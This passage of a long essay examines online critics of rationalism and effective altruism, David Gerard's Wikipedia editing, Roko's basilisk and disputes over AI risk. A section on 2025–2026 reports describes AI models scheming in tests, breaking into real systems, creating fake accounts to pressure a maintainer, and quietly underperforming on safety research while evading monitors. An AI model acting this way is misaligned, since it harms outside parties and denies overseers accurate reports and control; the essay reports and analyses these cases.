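Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, a 2015 post on Slate Star Codex. He wrote that we know the probability isn't 10^-66, because nothing is ever 10^-66. To show how small that is, he imagined an AI researcher about to start a dangerous program. In the same second, a tornado carries the researcher off, a meteorite hits them and terrorists blow them up. Trump and Sanders also tie in the presidential election, and the researcher turns out to have won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the odds of all this at 10^-65, ten times the figure Matthews had suggested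 might apply to a donation.

He argued more broadly that rough numbers can be useful if the conclusion holds despite large errors in them. He cited 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service, which estimated that a doctor saves four years of healthy life annually by treating patients, but could save 300 by giving a tenth of a typical doctor's salary to the best charities. Even if the estimate for treating patients were fifty times too low, donating would still save more.

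Alexander is right about 10^-66, and right that a guess can be good enough. But the AI example has a much smaller margin for error. Donating beats working as a doctor by a factor of 75, while AI safety beats malaria nets by only a factor of four, even on the generous assumption. One in a million and one in ten billion are both reasonable enough to pass Alexander's kind of sanity check, so it can't be used to choose between them. Counting Bostrom's future people would restore the margin, but that requires an argument that many people, including Alexander, consider philosophically shaky.

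The better reply is that the case for AI safety doesn't have to start from tiny probabilities. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), Alexander wanted people to argue about whether there is a high chance of everyone dying soon rather than whether we can affect the year 30,000. Matthew Yglesias agreed in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* that reducing such risks seems important even without a grand philosophy.

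On this view, "one in a million" is a donor's small share of a large effort. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and $10 billion of research would lower it to 9.9%. That saves eight million lives in expectation. A donor who gives $10 million pays for a thousandth of the research, and so saves 8,000 lives in expectation. People reason the same way when they give a small sum towards a large hospital.

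It avoids Pascal's wager but still relies on guesses. The 10% is a judgement, and so is the assumption that $10 billion would buy a tenth of a percentage point. Advances in AI since 2022 have made the 10% easier to believe, but they provide very little evidence about how much the money would achieve, which is the number a donor most needs.

### Where the money goes

Many people on SneerClub don't object to buying malaria nets. In the 2022 thread, one member said it was probably decent to look for charities that do the most measurable good per dollar. But the member added that if people talk about giving the money to think tanks that imagine future catastrophes, "you're probably in charlatan land".

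Some effective altruists have argued for moving money and talent away from the poor. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is among the most important things we can do. *Against Longtermism* quotes two philosophers who suggest that the considerations that might make it better for a donor to fund AI safety than to fight poverty might also make it better for a graduate to train as an AI safety researcher than as a development economist. Such arguments were familiar to Cegłowski, who recalled that people under communism were also told that everyday comforts had to wait until the world was fixed.

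Alexander's fullest defence is the Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, from November 2023. By then, the movement's ally Sam Bankman-Fried had turned out to be a fraudster, and board members linked to the movement had failed to oust OpenAI's chief executive. Alexander estimated that effective altruists had saved about 200,000 lives, mostly from malaria, and were now saving about 50,000 a year. He compared this with ending all American gun deaths, curing AIDS and melanoma in the United States and preventing an attack on the scale of 9/11, which would together save about 44,000. He also asked why, if global health was merely a distraction from AI, people without distractions had not achieved as much.

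He also thought the same small group of people cares about both causes, because people reach both by working out logically what matters. In 2015 he gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk, and admitted that he could not justify the limit except as a way to stay sane.

The malaria figures are good evidence against the claim that effective altruism does nothing for the poor, but they don't show whether donations to AI causes take money from malaria prevention. That depends on what the AI donors would have done otherwise. Some might have paid for bed nets, and others might have given nothing. Progress in AI doesn't settle the question either, because even if the danger has become more serious, some grants meant to reduce it may still be poor ones.

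A different objection came from inside the movement. When Pablo (2023) shared Alexander's post on the EA Forum, the forecaster Eli Lifland replied that the post showed effective altruism had done some very good things, but not that its overall effect was good. He argued that most of the movement's leaders care more about catastrophic risks than about malaria, so their work on those risks should count for a lot in judging its overall effect.

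Alexander's list of the movement's achievements includes helping to found Anthropic and developing the training technique that many people consider the key breakthrough behind ChatGPT. Someone who fears AI might count both as harms. The 200,000 lives saved by the nets are 0.0025% of eight billion. If the movement's part in the AI race raised the chance of extinction by more than that, then by the movement's own arithmetic it has caused more expected deaths than the nets have prevented. It may equally have lowered the chance by much more. Nobody can show which, so the reliance on invented numbers now weakens the defence of the movement as much as the attack on it.

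Alexander had explained what he wants from critics in Astral Codex Ten's *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism* (2022). Psychiatrists, he wrote, will happily agree that their whole field is racist, but get huffy if asked why they prescribe one form of ketamine and not a cheaper alternative. Sweeping criticism is easier to accept because it doesn't accuse anyone in particular or tell them to do anything differently. His example of specific criticism from effective altruism was a review which argued that a major funder's criminal justice programme had done less good than its other programmes, and that the funder should have noticed sooner.

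Zvi Mowshowitz, a rationalist blogger who had written a post arguing roughly the opposite, thought the psychiatrists were putting on a show. In a reply read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), he added that someone who really questioned psychiatry at its own conference would get funny looks and then be ignored. So fundamental criticism can also threaten people, unless it is a kind they are used to applauding.

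Some of SneerClub's jokes do better on Alexander's test than its theories do. The phrase "charlatan land" is sweeping, but posters in the thread about buying Harry Potter fan fiction for mathematics prizewinners named one grant, quoted the thin reasons for it and made clear what the funder should have done.

### Doom as a religion

Cegłowski called the fear of superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He said that believers who cannot accept God imagine building one, which will be either benevolent or the Devil. In his account, they say that the end is near, that there is still time to act, and that they need money. He counted four ways superintelligence was supposed to make people immortal, including resurrection from other people's memories.

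In the thread from 2017 or 2018, a SneerClub member followed the philosopher John Gray in tracing the rationalists' idea that history is heading for a final transformation back through Marx and the Enlightenment to Christianity. Another member was less sure, suggesting that people may simply be prone to see purpose everywhere, in which case the resemblance to Christianity could be superficial.

Even a perfect resemblance would not show that the belief is false. When someone posted Cegłowski's talk to LessWrong, a commenter used its opening story against him. Before the first atomic test, physicists had wondered whether the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The commenter pointed out that although this was an apocalyptic fear, the physicists did the calculation instead of mocking it.

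Cegłowski used the comparison more subtly. He argued that if people in strange robes persuade you that a UFO is coming, you should demand more evidence than usual, even if you can't fault their arguments, because you know how such stories usually end. He took part of this from Alexander, who had written about finding one crank history after another convincing until he noticed that they could not all be true. This is sensible advice for someone who cannot check the arguments, but it is less useful for judging evidence once there is some.

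In 2016, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and nobody could test it with the technology of the time. The complaint was fair then, but it is now out of date because researchers can put a model in a situation where deception would give it an advantage and observe what it does.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, adds a political criticism to the religious one. Torres (2022), in *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"*, describes a "secular religion" that seems to address humanity's deepest problems but actually justifies the preferences of elites. As one example, Torres cites Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who said that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario.

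Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru later coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The less familiar movements hope technology will transform human beings or spread them through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven overlap in ideas and people, inherit much from twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build human-level AI. SneerClub's members like the idea but dislike the acronym, so they write TREACLES instead.

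James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, replied in 2023 that the thesis resembles a conspiracy theory and leaves out futurists with egalitarian politics. The label also covers people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky, for example, wants to stop the AI race that Gebru and Torres say his ideology drives. And showing where these ideas came from doesn't settle whether they are true.

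The acronym is more useful for describing a social world, since people in these movements do share funders, friends and institutions. In his list of effective altruism's achievements, Alexander himself notes that he is slightly conflating it with rationalism and "AI doomerism" to avoid having to separate them. This makes it harder to fault critics for doing the same when they count the failures.

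### Doom as advertising

"Critihype" is the historian Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts a company's boasts but treats them as reasons for fear instead of hope. A firm that warns its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful. In 2026 a SneerClub member thought the trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about AI, looked like "just critihype the movie".

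The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a similar case on their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. In an episode recorded in December 2024, Bender said that OpenAI had depended from the start on the "myth" of a general intelligence that would work out how the company could make money. Hanna said that tech companies use such talk to lure investors.

Alexander's joking list of contradictory complaints about effective altruists includes the charges that they are "the PR arm of AI companies" and that they want to ban all AI research. These can both be partly true, since the movement helped to found Anthropic and also lobbied for tighter rules. A stronger reply to the PR charge is that Yudkowsky was warning about AI years before companies sold chatbots. Advertising therefore can't explain where the idea came from, though it may help to explain why companies repeat it.

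The motive behind a warning is also weak evidence of whether it is true, and some critics have been careless about this. On 17 September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reported tests of models from several developers, carried out with the evaluation company Apollo Research. OpenAI defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda, and the researchers found behaviour consistent with it in controlled conditions. The next day Pivot to AI, a news site hostile to the industry, ran the headline "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet".

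Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that same week that models were already scheming in limited but concerning ways. He was describing his own company's field of work, and the scheming had appeared in contrived tests, not real incidents. The headline was defensible for a while if readers took "exist" to mean an AI plotting outside such tests.

The events of 2026 have made this criticism much harder to defend. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment, so the models' behavior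 was misaligned but did not involve scheming.

The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reported something closer to deceit. During a test in July, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. But the model was still pursuing the task it had been given, not a secret plan of its own.

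OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, released in November, reported the nearest match to the definition. The company's GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16% of the graded items when researchers presented the work as making AI more capable, but about 10% when they presented matching work as safety research. The model did not admit to holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. This is far from a plot against humanity, but it is a real case of a model quietly doing worse work on safety.

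Suspicion of the companies is still reasonable. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they report on, and they decide what to publish. News that a model can break into other firms' computers is embarrassing, but it may also impress customers. That is a good reason to prefer evidence from people with nothing to sell. A government institute supplied such evidence about the fake accounts.

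## The 2023 closure on Reddit and how the criticism spread

On 12 June 2023, moderators shut nearly 7,200 Reddit forums to protest the company's decision to charge some outside apps for access to its data. The apps offered another way to browse Reddit. In *Your favorite subreddit is probably dark*, Morris (2023) expected the site to be much reduced for a couple of days.

r/SneerClub closed the same year and stayed closed for much longer. The protest is the likeliest reason, but that is an inference from the timing. Its members regrouped on awful.systems, which runs Lemmy, a Reddit-like program whose servers exchange posts, so people with accounts elsewhere can join in. The new community had 969 readers in October 2024 and 1,247 by spring 2026, still fewer than the 2,000 or so on Reddit in 2019. awful.systems also keeps an archive of the old Reddit threads.

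Members have more freedom on a friendly server. Its moderators announce that they ban "race scientists" and delete their posts, and nobody at Reddit can overrule them. When Reddit objected to links to Yarvin's newsletter, a regular posted the link on awful.systems instead.

The Reddit forum probably reopened in the summer of 2024. A post on awful.systems, up by about the start of August, credited "the return" to headlines about Google's AI Overviews. These AI-written answers above Google's search results had been repeating Reddit jokes as fact. Google launched the feature in May, according to Harding's *Annoyed Redditors tanking Google Search results illustrates perils of AI scrapers*.

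The post's writer suggested that if Reddit was going to sell its data to Google, members might as well "flood the zone with sludge". 404 Media recalled in *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith to Tell Its Users to Eat Glue* that others had made the same joke when the companies announced their deal. By 2026 members were copying posts between the two SneerClubs, and the awful.systems sidebar called the Reddit forum "our twin".

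### From RationalWiki to Wikipedia

With only a couple of thousand readers, SneerClub couldn't do much to the movement's reputation by itself, but some of its members also wrote in places with far more readers. David Gerard, a SneerClub regular, wrote in nearly all of them. He looks after RationalWiki's servers, has edited that site about 30,000 times, and has been a volunteer administrator of Wikipedia since 2004.

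In the 2024 article *Reliable Sources*, the pseudonymous blogger tracingwoodgrains went through three decades of Gerard's posts and edits. The article accuses Gerard of using his knowledge of Wikipedia's rules to control how the public sees the rationalists. Tracingwoodgrains has friends among the rationalists and admits to not being "a disinterested observer", but the article links to the edits it describes, so readers can check much of it.

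Sceptics founded RationalWiki in 2007 to refute pseudoscience and cranks, often by mocking them. Gerard's first page about LessWrong was fairly kind. He found most of the articles very interesting and thought Yudkowsky was clever, but complained of a personality cult. He joined LessWrong himself in October 2010 and wrote more than 3,000 comments there, most of them civil, before drifting away in 2014. By then he found much of the site "utterly offputting and repellent".

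That April he started RationalWiki's page on effective altruism, which described the movement as well-off libertarians congratulating one another. Two effective altruists tried to make the page fairer, but RationalWiki's editors, including Gerard, undid their changes. Years later, in a thread preserved in the *r/SneerClub archives*, a newcomer to the forum who wondered what effective altruism was got a link to the page, with the summary "it is neither altruistic, nor effective". The newcomer promised to read the page.

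SneerClub sent people to RationalWiki, but their members were not all the same people. In another thread from the *r/SneerClub archives*, a member thought the former Slate Star Codex fans arriving on the forum were probably a different crowd from "the RationalWiki types", who had never liked Yudkowsky.

### Roko's basilisk

The most famous story about LessWrong concerns a 2010 post by a user called Roko. The post discusses a future AI that does enormous good and would have done more if people had built it sooner. The AI cannot change the past, but people today might be frightened into helping if they expect it to punish anyone who knew about it and did not help. Only people who have heard the argument can feel the threat, so others named it after the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills those who look at it.

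Once the AI exists, punishing people gains it nothing, because by then they have either helped or they haven't. The threat is credible only under an unusual theory of rational choice, in which an AI would carry out a threat because it benefits from being the kind of AI that does. LessWrong's members liked discussing such theories, so the idea was less strange there than it sounds elsewhere.

Yudkowsky deleted the post, which made the story much more interesting. The early report was that one person had suffered nightmares, but in later versions several readers had suffered "nervous breakdowns". This exaggeration made a strange episode look like evidence that LessWrong makes people ill.

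Gerard was sure from the start that the basilisk would appear in every history of the site. According to tracingwoodgrains, he began working on RationalWiki's article about it in early 2013 and returned to it hundreds of times. In July 2014 the journalist David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in Slate. The next day the Wikipedia administrator Sandstein added a section on it to the LessWrong article. Gerard began editing that section a day later and became the article's main custodian.

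Gerard did not introduce the basilisk to Wikipedia. The dates also don't show that Auerbach got the story from RationalWiki, though a journalist looking it up in 2014 would very likely have found the page. A magazine could easily have taken an interest in a thought experiment about a vengeful computer god that was censored by the man who feared it. Gerard's influence is easier to see in how prominent the basilisk remained on Wikipedia. He cut other material that praised LessWrong and fought to keep a line suggesting that a taboo on discussing the basilisk had lasted five years.

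One LessWrong commenter recalled finding the site through a search, liking a few articles, then checking Wikipedia and coming away thinking that LessWrong was mostly right but "fixates a weird amount on the basilisk thing". A friend had concluded for the same reason that everyone there was an idiot. These are only two people, but they show how a short encyclopedia article can shape readers' impressions of a site when it describes almost nothing the site discusses except the basilisk.

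### How neoreaction got its own section

Gerard's edits about neoreaction are better evidence for the charge against him, because in that case the path from critic to encyclopedia is documented.

It began when TechCrunch accurately remarked that neoreactionaries sometimes appeared on technology forums, including LessWrong. Wikipedia's LessWrong article had a passing sentence about this. In 2016 Gerard was helping his old friend Elizabeth Sandifer with her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*. He said he had spent six months researching, editing and publicising it. Sandifer thanked him for pointing her to sources and cited RationalWiki's basilisk article. Her friend Adam Riggio then wrote an essay about the book, and Gerard added the essay to Wikipedia as a source for the link between LessWrong and neoreaction. The passing sentence eventually became a section.

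Someone reading the footnote would have taken Riggio for an independent source. Sandifer and Riggio may well have checked the claims themselves, but the reader had no way of knowing that the editor who added the essay had worked on the book it discussed. Gerard knew that sources Wikipedia treats as reliable can be wrong. In 2011 he told LessWrong that anyone who had ever been quoted in a newspaper would laugh at Wikipedia for treating newspapers as reliable sources.

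Gerard later added citations to Breitbart, which said that neoreaction had grown out of LessWrong's comments, and to the German newspaper FAZ. tracingwoodgrains suspects that both drew on pages Gerard had worked on. This remains a guess because one of the Breitbart writers could not remember the context, the other did not reply, and FAZ no longer had the notes.

Breitbart's version is wrong in any case, because Yarvin began his blog in 2007, two years before LessWrong opened. Earlier, when someone objected that neoreaction had few followers on LessWrong, Gerard himself had added to the article a survey in which fewer than 2% of members called themselves neoreactionaries. But even that small a share of LessWrong's members could make up much of the movement. On a site with 10,000 members, for example, 2% would be 200 people, or half of a movement of 400. The survey was still useful context,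 but Gerard came to question its reliability and later removed it.

In 2019 a Wikipedia editor deleted the section and complained that its sources had copied from earlier versions of the Wikipedia page or from RationalWiki. Gerard called the editor a fringe theorist and asked for proof, and the section stayed.

### Gerard, the Times and the ban

Gerard also sent material to Cade Metz for the New York Times profile of Slate Star Codex and encouraged him to print Alexander's surname. After the profile appeared, Gerard wrote that he had sent Metz "SO MUCH material" and could "see the ghosts" of it in the article.

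Gerard's boast shows that a committed opponent of Alexander was a source for the article and was then editing Wikipedia's account of the dispute about it. It does not prove that he determined what the article said, since people like to exaggerate their influence on a famous newspaper. Metz also had reason to be careful with him, having spent years reporting on misconduct at Wikipedia, including Gerard's.

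He had started the day after Alexander took down his blog in June 2020. He cut much of the page that dealt with anything else, and within days he added an academic paper that Alexander had written under his real name. Other editors removed the paper and Gerard kept restoring it. Listing someone's publications is normal on Wikipedia, but this paper was little known and Alexander was then asking people not to use his name, so it is hard to believe that Gerard added it out of concern for the bibliography.

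After the Times article came out, another Wikipedia editor listed critical responses to it, including pieces in The Hill and the libertarian magazine Reason. Gerard replied that none of them counted as a reliable source. He seems to have been wrong about Reason, at least, which Wikipedia rates as reliable over his objections.

Eventually someone proposed banning Gerard from editing about Alexander. Under Wikipedia's policy, an editor in a significant dispute with someone should not edit that person's biography. Gerard asked for evidence from his Wikipedia edits, which would have excluded everything he had written about Alexander elsewhere. One of his supporters argued that a conflict of interest would have to be two-sided, and another that sanctions should prevent harm, not punish people. Then Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, angrily asked how a conflict "obvious to anyone with eyes"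 could lead to only a warning, and the ban passed.

Wikipedia's community can restrict what a user edits without banning them from the whole site, and Gerard remained an administrator elsewhere on it. The decision was about whether he should write about Alexander, not whether his opinion of Alexander was correct. The 2014 email, which Topher Brennan had published independently of Wikipedia, suggests that some of Gerard's suspicions were reasonable.

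When tracingwoodgrains asked Gerard for comment, he replied that he couldn't see it as "any sort of productive use of my time" and that the public records should be enough to put something together. As far as the blogger knew, Gerard never responded to the ban.

### The objections on LessWrong

Many of LessWrong's readers enjoyed the article, but several objected to how it explained Gerard's motives. It tells the story as a breakup, in which Gerard loved the old internet and LessWrong, felt betrayed by both and took revenge. One reader pointed out that the real cause could have been something in his private life that no archive would show. Another, who had known Gerard online and found him baffling, said the article documented his behaviour carefully but announced his motives "seemingly out of nowhere". The blogger first defended the storytelling as the reason anyone would read so much about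 Wikipedia edits, but later accepted the second reader's criticism as useful.

The case against Gerard doesn't depend on whether he acted out of heartbreak or principle, because an editor who helps with a book and then cites a friend's essay about it has a conflict of interest either way.

Another commenter thought that much of what the article condemns is how Wikipedia works. Its editors are supposed to repeat what academics and journalists say, including their mistakes. That is a fair defence of removing weak sources, but Gerard's standards seem to have changed with his sympathies. On RationalWiki he wrote of the Huffington Post that "The truth is not in them", but on Wikipedia he called it a perfectly normal news organisation.

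On the EA Forum, a reader disputed the article's claim that neoreactionaries only occasionally turned up among rationalists. The reader wrote that even if this had once been true, Yarvin's afterparty at the Manifest conference showed that it no longer was. This is a good point about 2024, but it can't justify a citation Gerard added in 2016.

### What the critics produce now

Gerard now writes Pivot to AI, the news site that ran the "evil scheming AI" headline in September 2025. Another of its headlines was "We simulated the human mind with a chatbot. It didn't work". Like SneerClub's posters, Gerard takes one item and puts a sarcastic line above it, but he presents the result as news to people who may never have heard of LessWrong. Members of TechTakes, SneerClub's sister community on awful.systems, share the site's stories there.

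SneerClub still produces some careful work. In spring 2026 a member tried to find out who owns Lighthaven, the Berkeley campus where rationalists hold conferences. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, runs the campus. But the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a related charity, had listed the property in its tax filings, along with a large debt to an unnamed lender.

The member identified the lender from court papers. The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX had sued to recover money from CFAR, and FTX's trustees described a $20 million loan from Slimrock Investments, a company owned by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The loan covered the $16.5 million price of the hotel that became Lighthaven and $3.5 million of repairs. If the borrowers fail to pay, Slimrock can take the property. The member called this a hypothesis, although it is explicit in the court papers.

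CFAR's filing for 2024 valued its land, buildings and equipment at about $22.0 million and its secured debts at $20.8 million, or about 95% of the property's value. A sale at that value would leave only about $1.2 million after repaying the debt. This helps explain a remark by Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, that a Tallinn company owned all the equity in Lighthaven. Strictly speaking, a lender doesn't own equity, but this one had a claim on nearly all of the campus's value.

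The member's suspicions are less convincing than the documents. The member suspected that these groups told their members one thing and the tax authorities another. But Lightcone was a project inside CFAR until the end of 2024, as the same member explained in another thread, so it is not surprising that CFAR reported the campus. The member also suspected that Tallinn was collecting tax deductions for donations that came back to him as loan repayments. Showing that would require knowing whether Tallinn, who is Estonian, claims American deductions at all and how much the charity repays each year, and the thread includes neither fact.

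The thread also drew on a Guardian article about the FTX lawsuit. Gerard had boasted in 2024 of providing background for a harsh Guardian article about a rationalist conference, and this was probably that article. If so, SneerClub was citing an article that one of its regulars had helped with. There is nothing wrong with that, since the Guardian did its own reporting by emailing Tallinn's representatives and reading the complaint, but a reader should not count the forum and the newspaper as two separate sources.

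A thread from April 2026 was much worse than a joke about Harry Potter, because a guess about who committed a crime can do a lot more harm. After someone attacked a man's house with a bottle that failed to break, the poster wrote that the attacker was "Extremely likely" to be a LessWrong user, or at least radicalised by that sort of thinking, then admitted that not much else seemed to be known. When news came that someone had also shot at the house, the poster wondered whether the second attack was a "false flag", meaning a fake staged to discredit somebody. The post gave no evidence for either guess, though the poster did remind members not to write anything that sounded like support for violence.

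That thread had 131 points when the thread about Lighthaven's mortgage had 14, so someone glancing at the forum was more likely to see the guess. This doesn't prove that members prefer guesses, because violent news attracts more people than tax filings do.

### Descent or resemblance?

By autumn 2026, hostile essays about the AI safety movement were repeating charges familiar from SneerClub. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, for example, accuses rationalists of incubating race science and a fondness for autocracy. The similarity is poor evidence that the forum influenced the essay, because by then anyone could read the Times profile, Brennan's screenshots or Thorstad's long overview and reach the same conclusion without having heard of SneerClub. The commentary by segyges, for instance, depends on the email that Brennan released.

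The connection is much firmer where someone recorded it. Sandifer thanked Gerard in her book, Gerard claimed credit for material he sent to the Times, and Wikipedia preserves every edit he made. These records show that one unusually persistent critic reached a book, a newspaper and an encyclopedia. They don't show that every later complaint about the rationalists began with him, and some rationalists have themselves said many things that critics can quote.
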